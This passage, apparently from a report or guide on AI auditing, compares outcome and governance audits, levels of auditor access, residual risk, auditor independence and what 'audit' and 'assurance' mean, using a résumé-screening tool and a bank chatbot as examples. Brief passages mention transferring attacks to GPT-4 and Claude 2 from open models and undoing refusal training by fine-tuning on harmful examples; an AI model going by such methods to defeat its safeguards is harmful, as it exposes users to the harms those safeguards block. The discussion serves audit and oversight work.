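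The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Asking the same question in 3,000 slightly different ways might reveal little more than asking it once. Attackers search for requests that work and share them, rather than choosing requests at random. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, note that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. The auditor should report the number of trials, how they were chosen and the upper limit on the failure rate, and should say that the trials found no leaks rather than that the chatbot does not leak.

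### Outcome audits and governance audits

Outcome audits use methods such as impact ratios and repeated trials to examine what a system produces and how it affects people. Governance audits examine the company's policies, controls and decisions. New York City's rule on hiring tools requires an outcome audit, while European audits of large online platforms concentrate on governance.

An outcome audit can miss how a company got its results. Suppose the résumé tool's vendor sees the ratio of 0.75 and quietly lowers the pass mark for women until the tool selects 800 of the 4,000. The ratio is now 1.0, and an auditor who sees only the decisions will find nothing wrong. But as *The argument for holistic AI audits* points out, changing scores on the basis of a protected characteristic such as sex is illegal under the US Civil Rights Act of 1991. The auditor could discover the adjustment by reading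 the code or interviewing the engineers, and might also detect it by submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's sex.

A governance audit can fail to detect that safeguards don't work. A vendor may have a sound bias policy, a committee that meets every month and complete minutes, while its tool still selects women at three-quarters of the rate for men. Good procedures make good results more likely, but by how much is uncertain. Kim and colleagues say they rely on a widely accepted premise that the way people design and govern a system shapes its behaviour. They also say their framework does not establish a causal link.

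The two kinds of audit work best together because each raises questions for the other. If the outcome auditor finds a ratio of 0.75, the governance auditor can ask who at the company knew about it and what they did. If the minutes record complaints from older applicants, the outcome auditor can compare selection rates by age. Combining the audits costs more and requires a wider range of skills, so it makes most sense for systems that could do serious harm.

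### How much access the auditor needs

What an auditor can verify depends on what the company lets the auditor see. Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can use | Possible use on the résumé tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Submit pairs of résumés and compare the scores |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Find decisions that a tiny change in probability would reverse |
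| White-box | The whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), with the ability to train it further | Check whether its internal calculations contain information about an applicant's sex |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the company's own test results | Learn whether the vendor knew about a bias problem before release |

An auditor with black-box access, who can query a system but not see inside it, can prove that a failure exists with a single bad answer and can estimate how often common failures occur. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* recommends this access as the minimum for any audit. The same training data can produce models that behave very differently, so an auditor who studies only the data or the training method cannot be sure how the finished system behaves. Querying the system avoids that problem and exposes few trade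 secrets. The auditor can also use the same test on products that work in different ways, much as a safety agency can crash-test any make of car.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient, partly because the possible inputs are endless and the auditor has to guess which ones matter. An auditor with white-box access can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use the results to search for a failure. A black-box auditor can try many inputs, or develop an attack on a different model whose weights are available and see whether it also works on the model being audited. The researchers report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models in 2023, were first developed on other models. But they argue that an auditor using only black-box methods would miss some kinds of failure entirely.

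White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may tell users what they want to hear about politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect answers and look for signs of pandering, but white-box access lets the auditor check whether the model's internal state differs between users who say they are liberal and users who say they are conservative. Finding no difference is stronger evidence than the answers alone that the model does not adapt to users' politics, though it is not proof, because the methods for reading a model's internal state are imperfect and can miss a difference.

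An auditor with white-box access can also test a model by training it further. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo much of that. An auditor who tries this can learn what an attacker might get the model to do if it leaked or if the company let customers train it.

To answer some questions, an auditor needs company documents as well as access to the model. Around 2017, Facebook's system for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as "likes". The company's own data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. The public learned of this only in 2021, through a whistleblower. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* suggests that an earlier audit of how Facebook built the system might have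 made the company justify the weighting or abandon it.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* accepts that black-box access is not always enough, but argues that full access is often unnecessary. How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. To calculate an impact ratio, the auditor needs reliable records of who applied and whom the tool selected, and the model's weights would add little. Black-box tests are much too weak to support a claim that a model has no hidden dangerous abilities. They are also unreliable if the provider alters the answers the auditor receives, and *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) finds that altering only a few answers can sometimes hide unfairness.

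Companies object that deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work on a model without taking a copy away. A company could let them run white-box tests remotely while the weights stay on its own servers. It could also give them a mock model for developing their tests, then run those tests on the real one. For the most sensitive work, auditors could work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules already bind financial auditors to secrecy. Employees who leave to join a rival may be a greater risk than auditors.

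Remote access lets auditors examine a model without the company handing it over, but it does not remove every risk. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some test results could help an outsider reconstruct a model's weights, and that nobody has yet worked out how to make remote access flexible, thorough and secure at the same time. They suggest letting a company object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate the dispute. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers cannot otherwise tell how far to trust a clean result.

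### Records that must exist first

Access is of little use to an auditor if the company never kept the evidence. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of a system, and of the processes around it, to be evaluated independently and systematically against set standards. The paper distinguishes this from transparency, which means information about the system is available, and from explainability, which means people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. A system can be auditable even if nobody can fully explain its decisions, if the company has kept good records of its data, tests, versions and use.

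For the résumé tool, the auditor would need a log of every application, with the version of the tool that scored it, the score, that day's cut-off and the final decision. The log would have to be complete, so the auditor might compare it with the employer's separate list of applicants. If the vendor had deleted the records of people who withdrew or whose files caused an error, the selection rates could be wrong.

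The log also has to record enough detail to test the company's claim. To check that recruiters read the rejected résumés, the auditor needs more than a record that someone opened each file, because a recruiter could open 300 files in ten minutes without reading them. Opening and closing times would be better evidence, though they cannot prove that anyone was paying attention.

Some missing evidence is impossible to recover. If applicants did not state their sex, the auditor cannot include them in the impact ratio without guessing. If many did not answer, the ratio of 0.75 might describe only those who did. Lam and colleagues require the company to disclose the number of applicants who did not state their sex, and to justify its method if it inferred their sex from other information.

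Interviews are a poor substitute for missing records. In both of Kim and colleagues' trials, people had joined or left the project, and three successive teams had worked on the housing agency's model. One user at the agency said it "felt a little messy" to answer questions about work done long before.

Companies often keep poor records because documentation takes time and developers work on several projects at once. Verma and colleagues report that many in the industry consider documentation optional. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation and automatic logs for high-risk systems, a category that covers many hiring tools. Where no such rule applies, a buyer can write the same requirements into the contract before using the tool.

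## How is risk reduced to a residual level, and who judges whether that is enough?

When an auditor finds a fault, someone has to fix it and someone has to check whether the fix worked. Companies reduce risk through technical changes to the system and procedural changes to how people build, use and monitor it. The risk that remains after these changes is the residual risk.

### Technical and procedural fixes

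Suppose the résumé tool's vendor wants to raise the impact ratio of 0.75. Its engineers can change the data, the model or the output.

If the tool learned from decisions that favoured men, the engineers can rebalance those decisions before training it again. Koshiyama and colleagues list reweighing as one method. Suppose the old decisions followed the same pattern as last year's results, in which 1,800 of 10,000 applicants succeeded, including 600 of the 4,000 women and 1,200 of the 6,000 men. If success had nothing to do with sex, 18 per cent of each group would have succeeded, or 720 women and 1,080 men. The engineers therefore count each successful woman as 720 ÷ 600 = 1.2 people and each successful man as 1,080 ÷ 1,200 = 0.9. They adjust the weights of unsuccessful applicants in the same way, which gives both sexes an 18 per cent success rate in the training data.

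Engineers can also change the model, for example by penalising it during training whenever it selects men and women at different rates, or by removing information that stands in for sex. Removing sex itself is often not enough. Koshiyama and colleagues examined a mortgage model that never received the applicant's sex, and found that income still mattered much more to its decisions about women than about men.

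Changes to the output come last. The vendor could send borderline résumés to a recruiter instead of rejecting them automatically. It could also close the gap by lowering the pass mark for women, but that would be illegal in the United States.

Other risks need different fixes. For example, a company worried that its chatbot leaks personal data can remove names from the training data, or limit how many questions each user may ask so that extracting the data takes longer.

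Procedural measures include training staff, keeping records, having people review decisions and monitoring the system after launch. *The argument for holistic AI audits* recommends documenting how the team collected its training data and why it chose a particular model. These records protect applicants only indirectly, by making it less likely that a new engineer will unknowingly undo a fix.

### How much credit a control deserves

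According to Klokner's *AI in the Audit Room* (2026), most organisations that use AI have a policy for it, but far fewer test whether the policy works. An auditor should credit a control only to the extent that someone has shown it works. Showing this takes two checks, which accountants call design effectiveness and operating effectiveness.

The auditor first checks whether the control is designed so that it would reduce the harm if everyone followed it. Suppose recruiters are meant to reread every résumé that the tool rejects. If they see the tool's low score first, they may simply agree with it. The design check comes first because there is little point in reviewing a year of records for a control that could not have worked.

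If the design is sound, the auditor checks whether people followed it throughout the period. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 500 good applicants a year. In a trial, recruiters who reread rejected résumés with the scores hidden catch 80 per cent of the mistakes. If recruiters reread every rejected résumé, the control would leave 100 wrongful rejections. But the auditor finds from the logs that they reread only 60 per cent, so the control catches 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 per cent of the mistakes and leaves 260. This estimate depends on recruiters being as careful in ordinary work as in the trial, and on the résumés they skipped being no different from the ones they read.

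An auditor can't make the second check on a control that started last week. Short audits have a similar weakness. Brundage and colleagues say an audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels, which typically takes a few weeks, cannot detect gaps between a company's documentation and its practice.

Auditors also need to check both that a technical fix works and that it is in use. An auditor might confirm that a corrected model treats women better while the employer keeps using the old one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to verify that the system they tested is the one in use.

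### The résumé tool after the fix

Suppose the vendor finds that its tool marks people down for career breaks, which are more common on women's résumés. The vendor removes that information and retrains the tool. The auditor then tests the retrained version on 10,000 new applicants, again 6,000 men and 4,000 women.

- Selection rate for men: 1,140 ÷ 6,000 = 19 per cent
- Selection rate for women: 684 ÷ 4,000 = 17.1 per cent
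- Impact ratio: 17.1 ÷ 19 = 0.90
- 95 per cent confidence interval: about 0.83 to 0.98

The whole interval is above 0.8, so the auditor can now say with 95 per cent confidence that the tool meets the four-fifths benchmark. The whole interval is also below 1, so women probably still do slightly worse.

The auditor lowers the likelihood rating for bias from 4 to 2. Severity stays at 4, because an unfair rejection harms an applicant as much as it did before. The score therefore falls from 16 to 8 (2 × 4). The ratings only rank harms, so a halved score doesn't mean that the risk has halved. The new likelihood rating depends on how the auditor defines the harm. A 2 is reasonable if the harm is selecting women at less than four-fifths of the men's rate, but too low if the harm is any disadvantage to women.

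The retest needs new applicants because the engineers used last year's applicants to find the fault, and their fix may suit those people especially well. They may also have tried many versions and kept the best. If they tried 20 versions, none truly better than the original, and the results varied independently, the best would typically score about 0.82 by luck alone. Results from versions tested on the same people tend to vary together, so the gain from luck would be smaller, but it could still turn a narrow failure into a pass.

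For the same reason, Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at an auditor's test material or train on it without consent. They suggest that auditors add distinctive "canary" data to the test so they can later check whether a model has trained on it.

When the fixed tool is tested on new applicants, the ratio could rise even if the fix did nothing, for example because more women applied this year for the jobs that are easier to get. To check, the auditor can also run the old version of the tool on the new applicants. If the old version still gives a ratio of about 0.75, the fix probably caused the improvement.

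The fix may also have made other risks worse. Without using career breaks, the tool might rely more on graduation dates and reject more older applicants. It might also be worse at identifying people who would do the job well. The vendor may have had to collect more data on applicants' sex to measure the problem, which adds to the privacy risk. Koshiyama and colleagues say such fixes require the company to retrain and reassess the model. The auditor should therefore repeat the earlier tests for accuracy, privacy and other kinds of bias, as well as the test the tool failed.

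### Measuring, tolerating and accepting risk

A residual score of 8 does not tell the employer whether to use the tool. People often run three decisions together at this point:

- **How much risk remains?** This is a question of evidence. The auditor can answer it, or can check the company's own answer.
- **How much risk is tolerable?** Legislators and regulators decide this where the law sets a limit. Otherwise it falls to the board of the company that will use the system, preferably before anyone has seen the results.
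- **Will the company accept the risk that remains?** This decision belongs to a manager who has the authority to stop the project and will answer for the consequences.

An example from Koshiyama and colleagues shows why evidence cannot settle whether the remaining risk is low enough. They plot many versions of one algorithm by performance and by bias, measured as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes. They then require bias between −0.1 and 0.1 and a performance score of at least 0.53, and only three versions qualify. A tighter limit on bias might rule out all three, and a looser one would probably let in more. The data show which versions meet the limits, but not where to set them. To decide that, Koshiyama and colleagues suggest consulting the business and its users, and looking at regulations, standards and common practice.

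Rejected applicants bear most of the risk from the résumé tool but have no seat on the employer's board, which is a good reason for the law to set at least a minimum standard. Brundage and colleagues mention proposals for governments to decide how much risk is tolerable in certain areas and let private bodies find efficient ways to stay below that level.

An auditor who tells the employer that a limit of 8 is low enough has become a decision-maker. The employer can then rely on the auditor's approval instead of its own judgement, and the auditor can no longer independently judge whether that limit was sensible.

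In practice, auditors cannot entirely avoid judging how much residual risk is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own metrics and criteria for success, and say that frontier AI has no universally accepted criteria detailed enough to use. The auditor can still compare the company's risk limit with the law and with what similar companies do, report that it is too loose, and leave the company to defend or change it. If the auditor has to supply a limit because no one else has set one, the auditor should state this in the report.

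The accord that six AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 separates some of these roles. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. The company runs controls, an internal team checks that they operate as intended, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems. As described, none of the four layers sets a tolerable level of risk.

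### Should the auditor recommend the fix?

Koshiyama and colleagues count mitigation as a stage of the audit. They assume that the auditor will recommend fixes, perhaps as a range of options or as a requirement. The company then rebuilds the system, and another audit checks whether it meets its targets. *Risk mitigation in algorithmic accountability* (2020) also lists advice as one outcome of an audit.

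Carrier and Brown (2021) draw a much firmer line between auditing and consulting in *Taxonomy*, which they wrote for ForHumanity, a non-profit that drafts rules for AI audits. In their scheme, auditors compare a result with a rule, while consultants advise on how to achieve the result. If a rule says that all employees must complete a course, an auditor checks whether they all did. A consultant advises on whether the company should teach it in person or online. ForHumanity's licence terms forbid a firm from serving the same client in both roles within 12 months.

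This rule addresses what accountants call the self-review threat, the risk that auditors will go easy on their own earlier work. If the auditor told the vendor to remove career breaks and the retest failed, the auditor would have to admit that the advice was bad, possibly to a client who paid for it. The auditor might also repeat an oversight unintentionally, because someone who did not think about age when designing the fix may not think about it when testing the fix.

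Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, raises the same concern about the White House accord, which calls for independent assessments but does not define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that a firm's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if the firm helped design the controls it is assessing. Both sides have commercial interests in this question. Schellman provides accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do the work. Brown runs BABL AI, while Koshiyama's company, Holistic AI, would lose business if auditors could not help with mitigation.

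Much of the case for separating auditing from advice comes from financial auditing, where regulators still worry about firms that sell other services to the companies they audit. *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Britain's Financial Reporting Council warned audit firms not to exaggerate their use of AI to sell clients additional services. The comparison is sensible, but it is not direct evidence that AI auditors who give advice reach worse conclusions.

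The main argument for letting auditors give advice is that findings are no use without remedies. After weeks of testing, the auditor may understand the fault better than anyone at the company, and a small vendor may not have a bias specialist. Clearer advice might also have prompted some of the public responses that the Belfer Center's review found missing, although a company that does not want to act can ignore advice as easily as findings.

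The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between assurance and consulting, but they also want audit reports to recommend fixes. An auditor can do both by saying what the company must achieve and leaving the method to others. For example, the auditor could tell a vendor to reduce the gap between men and women, then test the new version on fresh applicants and check for age bias. An auditor who told the vendor to delete the career-break field and count each successful woman as 1.2 people would become one of the tool's designers. Many recommendations will fall between these two, and the more detailed they are, the stronger the case for having someone other than the auditor do the retest.

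The usual compromise is for separate people to give the advice and judge the result. They can be two teams in one firm, which is cheaper but leaves both teams with an interest in the firm's income and reputation. Two firms give better protection, but the second must spend time learning how the system works, and few qualified people are available. Two teams in one firm may be enough for a low-risk tool if the auditor tells readers about the arrangement. The extra cost of a second firm is easier to justify for systems that could do serious harm.

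Dividing the work between firms does not remove every conflict of interest. Schellman describes a partnership with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) to certify AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, while Schellman collects audit evidence, writes reports and provides "certification guidance". That guidance is harmless if it means explaining the rules, but creates the problem Desai warns about if it means helping clients to pass. AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents. It therefore has a reason to test carefully, because it could have to pay for failures, but also a reason to certify more customers.

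### How an audit ends

Before finishing, the auditor usually shows the company a draft. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors and add evidence. They also want the company's objections recorded so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. The auditor then reaches one of four conclusions taken from financial auditing.

| Conclusion | Meaning | Possible example for the résumé tool |
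|---|---|---|
| Clean, or unqualified | The system meets the criteria in all important respects | The tool passes every test, and the vendor's records support its claims |
| Qualified | The system meets the criteria except for a specific, limited problem | The tool passes, but the vendor has no bias results for warehouse jobs |
| Adverse | The failures are serious and widespread | Women pass at 0.75 of the men's rate, changing the first name changes the score, and nobody can stop a release |
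| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks the evidence to reach a conclusion | The vendor has deleted its records of rejected applicants |

Carrier and Brown prefer rules with only two outcomes, compliant and non-compliant. Such rules make it harder for an auditor to disguise a failure as a minor reservation. A qualified conclusion gives readers more information, but hurried buyers may see that the tool passed and overlook the exception.

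A disclaimer can also suit a company that would rather the auditor not reach a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against the company.

Even a clean conclusion covers only the criteria the auditor applied. Koshiyama and colleagues point out that a system can conform to the standard used in an audit and still break laws that the standard does not cover. The report should therefore state the scope, any exclusions and the level of assurance, which indicates how much work supports the conclusion.

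Each unresolved finding needs an owner, a deadline and a description of the evidence needed to close it. The auditor should close a finding only after seeing that evidence. A promise to retrain the résumé tool is not enough, and neither is an untested new version. If the company decides not to fix the problem, the auditor should record who accepted the risk and leave the finding in the report.

### When the conclusion expires

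An audit's conclusion can become out of date within days if the company changes the system. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to specify the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how people access it. If one of these changes materially, the certificate should lose its status or drop to a lower level until someone has reviewed the change.

For the résumé tool, the conclusion might lapse if the vendor retrains the model, if the employer sets a cut-off score outside the range the auditor tested, or if the employer starts using the tool for a new kind of job. Correcting a spelling mistake on the login page should not matter. Many changes are harder to classify, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new review.

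One recommendation is to check different things at different frequencies. An auditor might examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for behaviour that can change from day to day. New York City requires an audit of hiring tools every year, and the AIUC scheme tests agents every quarter.

More frequent monitoring can cause false alarms if each check uses less data. Suppose the employer receives its 10,000 applications evenly over the year and suspends the certificate whenever the monthly impact ratio falls below 0.8. With about 830 applicants a month, a tool with a long-run ratio of 0.90 would fall below 0.8 by chance in roughly 22 per cent of months, causing two or three false alarms a year. Using the previous 12 months of data would reduce the chance of a false alarm at each check to less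 than 1 per cent, but a real fault could then go unnoticed for months. The employer could instead investigate when a monthly ratio is low, and suspend the certificate only if the investigation finds a fault or the low ratio persists.

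## What is the difference between an audit and assurance?

The difference between an audit and assurance depends on who is using the words. Accountants treat assurance as a class of work in which an independent professional checks information for other people, and an audit as one kind of assurance. The British government uses "assurance" for any way of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust, and treats auditing as one technique among many. In software safety and in the NTIA's glossary, assurance means the justified confidence in a claim that results from the work.

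Suppose a bank wants to buy a customer-service chatbot. The vendor sends it an outside firm's "assurance report" on the chatbot's safety controls, including a filter that blocks requests for help with fraud and a system that alerts a trained staff member when a customer mentions suicide. How much the bank can infer from the report's title depends on which definition of "assurance" the firm used.

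### The accountants' meaning

The main international standard for this work is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), written for accountants by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner gathers enough appropriate evidence to reach a conclusion about some information, to increase other people's confidence in it. The work needs three parties, an appropriate subject, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report, the same five elements that ICAEW's guide describes.

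Accountants usually reserve "audit" for an examination of financial statements. ISAE 3000's full title refers to assurance engagements "other than audits or reviews of historical financial information". Strictly speaking, an accountant who examines a chatbot under this standard therefore provides assurance but does not perform an audit. Lawmakers do not always follow this usage. European law requires "audits" of large online platforms, and *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) reports that the European Commission based its method for these audits on ISAE 3000.

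The American equivalent is a set of attestation standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AICPA based the main ones on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued*. The most thorough service is an "examination". The practitioner gathers enough evidence to give an opinion on whether a subject meets the criteria, or on whether a statement about it is fair, according to the definition reproduced by CAMICO, an insurer of accounting firms. A "review" involves less work. *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*, also in the Journal of Accountancy, explains that an examination gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. An American firm could therefore examine the chatbot's controls as rigorously as a financial auditor would examine accounts,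 without calling its work an audit.

The IAASB has a separate standard for sustainability reports but none for AI. According to its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the board has considered adding "AI and cybersecurity assurance" to the technology issues it tracks, and its staff will present recommendations on new kinds of assurance work in December 2026. The AICPA is revising its general standards, but the changes would apply only from June 2029, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*.

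If the firm followed ISAE 3000, the bank can infer that the firm was independent of the vendor, worked under a code of ethics and had enough evidence for its conclusion. The firm doesn't have to be an accounting firm, as long as it meets equally demanding requirements. The bank should look for a plain statement that the firm followed the standard, because the IAASB warns that vaguer wording, such as "by reference to" ISAE 3000, may mislead readers.

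### The British government's meaning

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) uses "assurance" much more broadly. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which the previous government published, companies that build AI, companies that use it and outside firms can all carry out assurance. The department's list of techniques includes bias audits, compliance audits, certification, performance testing and formal verification, according to UKAuthority's *DSIT unveils portfolio of AI assurance techniques*. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources takes the same broad view in its *Terms and definitions*.

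If the firm used this vocabulary, the bank can infer only that the firm measured or evaluated something and wrote down what it found. The firm may have given an independent opinion on the controls, listed risks for the vendor to consider, or run tests without judging whether the results were good enough. The vendor's tests of its own chatbot would also count as assurance. The bank has to find out which technique the firm used before it can decide how much to rely on the report.

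### Assurance as justified confidence

The NTIA defines AI assurance as the product of practices that can provide "justified confidence" that a system works as claimed and is trustworthy in its context. It treats an audit as a tool for producing assurance. The agency took the phrase "justified confidence" from MITRE, an American non-profit that does government research, and traced it to international software standards. Safety engineers often set out their reasoning in an "assurance case", which states a claim, presents the evidence and explains why the evidence supports it.

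Under this definition, the bank cannot tell from the title whether it has any assurance. A firm can write a long report and still give the bank no good reason for confidence. The bank might also get its confidence from several sources, such as the report, a trial of its own and the chatbot's record with other customers. Assurance also depends on context. If the firm tested the chatbot on questions about parcel deliveries, the bank has learned little about how the chatbot will treat someone who cannot repay a loan.

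### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. The table applies them to a vendor's claim about its controls.

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the firm's conclusion is wrong | Acceptably low | Higher, but low enough for the report to be useful |
| Typical work | Assessing where errors are likely, examining how the vendor produced its figures, and checking records in detail | Mostly questioning staff and looking for odd patterns in overall figures, with fewer records checked |
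| Form of the conclusion | "In our opinion, the controls operated effectively" | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the controls did not operate effectively" |

Suppose the vendor claims that a trained person joined every conversation mentioning suicide within five minutes. The firm decides that the claim would be materially wrong if staff were late for 5 per cent of these conversations. For limited assurance, it questions the manager, compares monthly response times and checks ten records. For reasonable assurance, it checks 60 records and tests whether the system's clock is accurate. If staff were late for 5 per cent of the conversations, a random sample of ten records would have about a 60 per cent chance of including no late responses (0.95¹⁰), while a sample of 60 would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.95⁶⁰).

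These sample sizes are invented, and ISAE 3000 does not set any. The IAASB says nobody can ordinarily quantify the level of assurance. The monthly figures might also reveal the delays even if the ten records did not. But the bank should still be careful with "nothing has come to our attention", because the less the firm examines, the easier it is to write those words truthfully.

The IAASB has rules to prevent abuse of limited assurance, which must increase readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". The firm must summarise its work in its report and tell readers that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. If it finds signs of a serious error, it must investigate further. It may not switch from reasonable to limited assurance because it cannot get enough evidence. In the United States, even a review requires more than asking staff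 questions, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

Even with these rules, limited assurance ranges from barely useful to almost as strong as reasonable assurance. The bank has to read the summary of the work to see where the report falls.

The level of assurance describes confidence in the claim, not the quality of the chatbot. One firm could give reasonable assurance that the fraud filter on a bank's chatbot blocks 60 per cent of harmful requests, and another could give limited assurance that a rival bank's filter blocks 99 per cent. The first bank would have stronger evidence for its claim, even though its filter is worse. The AI Assurance Levels proposed for frontier developers are a separate scale.

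### Who makes the claim

In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, someone other than the assurance firm, often the vendor, measures the controls against the criteria. For example, the vendor might state that its filter blocked 97 per cent of the requests on an agreed list. The firm then concludes whether that figure is materially correct. In a direct engagement, the firm runs the requests through the filter itself and reports its own figure.

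Both arrangements have drawbacks. In an attestation engagement, the vendor can choose a flattering claim, although the firm must refuse criteria that are irrelevant or incomplete. In a direct engagement, the firm takes its own measurements, so no one else has checked them. The vendor cannot turn a direct engagement into an attestation engagement by later signing a statement that accepts responsibility for the firm's figures.

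American accountants use "attestation" for both arrangements. *Expanding Options for Providing Attestation Services* (Hepp, Reinstein and Weirich) explains that a standard issued in 2020 added direct examinations to the attestation services accountants can offer. An American "attestation report" may therefore contain the accounting firm's own measurements.

A vendor can also make an accurate statement about a control that failed. Suppose the vendor admits that its fraud filter was off for three weeks in July, and that this breached the criteria. Under ISAE 3000, the firm would normally give a qualified or adverse conclusion about the filter. If its contract requires a conclusion about the vendor's statement instead, the firm can give a clean one, but it must add a paragraph drawing attention to the admission. The bank could then read that the vendor's statement is "fairly stated" and miss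 that the filter was off.

### Certification, conformity assessment and consultancy

Several other services produce documents that look like audit or assurance reports. A conformity assessment demonstrates that something meets specified requirements, and a company can sometimes carry out its own. In certification, an outside body checks that the requirements are met and issues a certificate.

A certificate may cover a company's management instead of its product. For example, a company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Brown points out that this certificate, like a governance audit, does not show how the company's AI performs, and recommends adding assurance engagements for technical claims about its systems. The recommendation is sensible, though Brown's company sells AI audits.

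In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the firm agree on a set of checks, and the firm reports the results without drawing a conclusion. The firm might write that it sent 1,000 requests from an attached list and that the filter blocked 962. The bank could find this useful, but would have to decide for itself whether the list was realistic and whether 962 was enough.

Consulting usually benefits only the client, who agrees on the scope with the consultant. But the IAASB treats any service that meets its definition of assurance as assurance, whatever the contract calls it. An assurance report can also contain advice. Kim and colleagues' template for an "assurance report" includes recommendations for improving the system, and ISAE 3000 allows recommendations if the firm keeps them clearly separate from its conclusion.

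### The expectation gap

Auditors use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what readers think the auditor has promised in a report and what the auditor meant to promise. The bank might take a clean report on two controls to mean that the whole chatbot is safe. It might also assume that the controls will keep working, although a firm that reports on the first half of the year normally draws no conclusion about the second. But readers are sometimes right to be disappointed, because the firm did less work than the standard required.

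*Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), a study by Thinks Insight & Strategy for the British government, provides some evidence about how people interpret these words. Its 35 participants each attended two focus groups. Some took "audit" to mean thorough, regular checks, although an auditor may examine a system only once. Participants often thought "governance" meant outside rules such as legislation, when the researchers meant the company's internal arrangements. For most, knowing that a product was certified was enough to build trust.

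The study was small, and participants reacted to terms and short explanations, not complete reports. A bank with its own lawyers and engineers should be harder to mislead. People can also expect too little. Many participants said they would not trust a self-driving car no matter what safety testers concluded.

The IAASB tries to narrow the gap by regulating what firms write. A firm that issues a symbol, such as a badge for a website, must also make a written report readily available. If a law prescribes the wording of a report and readers might misunderstand it, the firm must consider adding an explanation. If no explanation would help, the firm must turn down the work unless the law requires it to accept.

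These rules help careful readers, but the focus groups suggest that many people will never open the report. Participants wanted shortcuts and had little interest in the details of how someone had checked a product.

### Should everyone use the words strictly?

One response to the expectation gap is to limit who may use the words "audit" and "assurance". Carrier and Brown complain that people call any close look at an algorithm an "audit", which confuses both the public and the companies that own the algorithms. In their scheme for ForHumanity, anyone who offers an audit or assurance must have certified staff, be independent, apply rules written by a third party and publish a report. They must also accept liability for wrongly declaring that a system complies.

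An audit differs from assurance in that it needs pass-or-fail rules, which Carrier and Brown prefer. Assurance can use looser guidelines, such as the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI. Carrier and Brown concluded in 2021 that most work on AI up to then, whatever people called it, was at best assessment or consulting.

If everyone followed this scheme, the bank could learn a great deal from a report's title, and the vendor could not present a consultant's memo as an audit. But Carrier and Brown's definitions differ from those accountants use. Accountants usually call an engagement an audit when its subject is financial, and ISAE 3000 allows a firm to restrict its report to particular readers. A firm could therefore follow ISAE 3000 but fail to meet ForHumanity's definition of assurance because only the bank received the report. ForHumanity also has an interest in the outcome, since it writes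 audit rules, trains practitioners and licenses firms.

The best argument for an umbrella term is that few AI systems can yet be audited in the strict sense. Brown, writing five years after the taxonomy, says practitioners still have to develop most of their criteria for each job, and calls the lack of suitable criteria for technical claims the central problem. In the meantime, risk assessments and performance tests can find serious faults. A government that wants companies to use these methods needs a name for all of them, and calling them all "audits" would add to the confusion.

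A serious weakness of the umbrella term is that it covers both a vendor's tests of its own chatbot and an independent firm's opinion. Participants in the focus groups thought that who did the checking mattered as much as how they did it, and they distrusted checks by developers alone. *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024) surveyed 1,347 British business leaders and managers, and half said that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" had different meanings. Respondents saw an audit as more formal and more likely to involve an outsider. One interviewee from a bank called the term "AI assurance" "too woolly".

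"Assurance" in the broad sense is a reasonable name for an industry or a government policy, but it is confusing as the title of a report. A firm can avoid most of the confusion by stating on the first page which standard it followed, along with the scope and the level of assurance.

### What the choice of word changes

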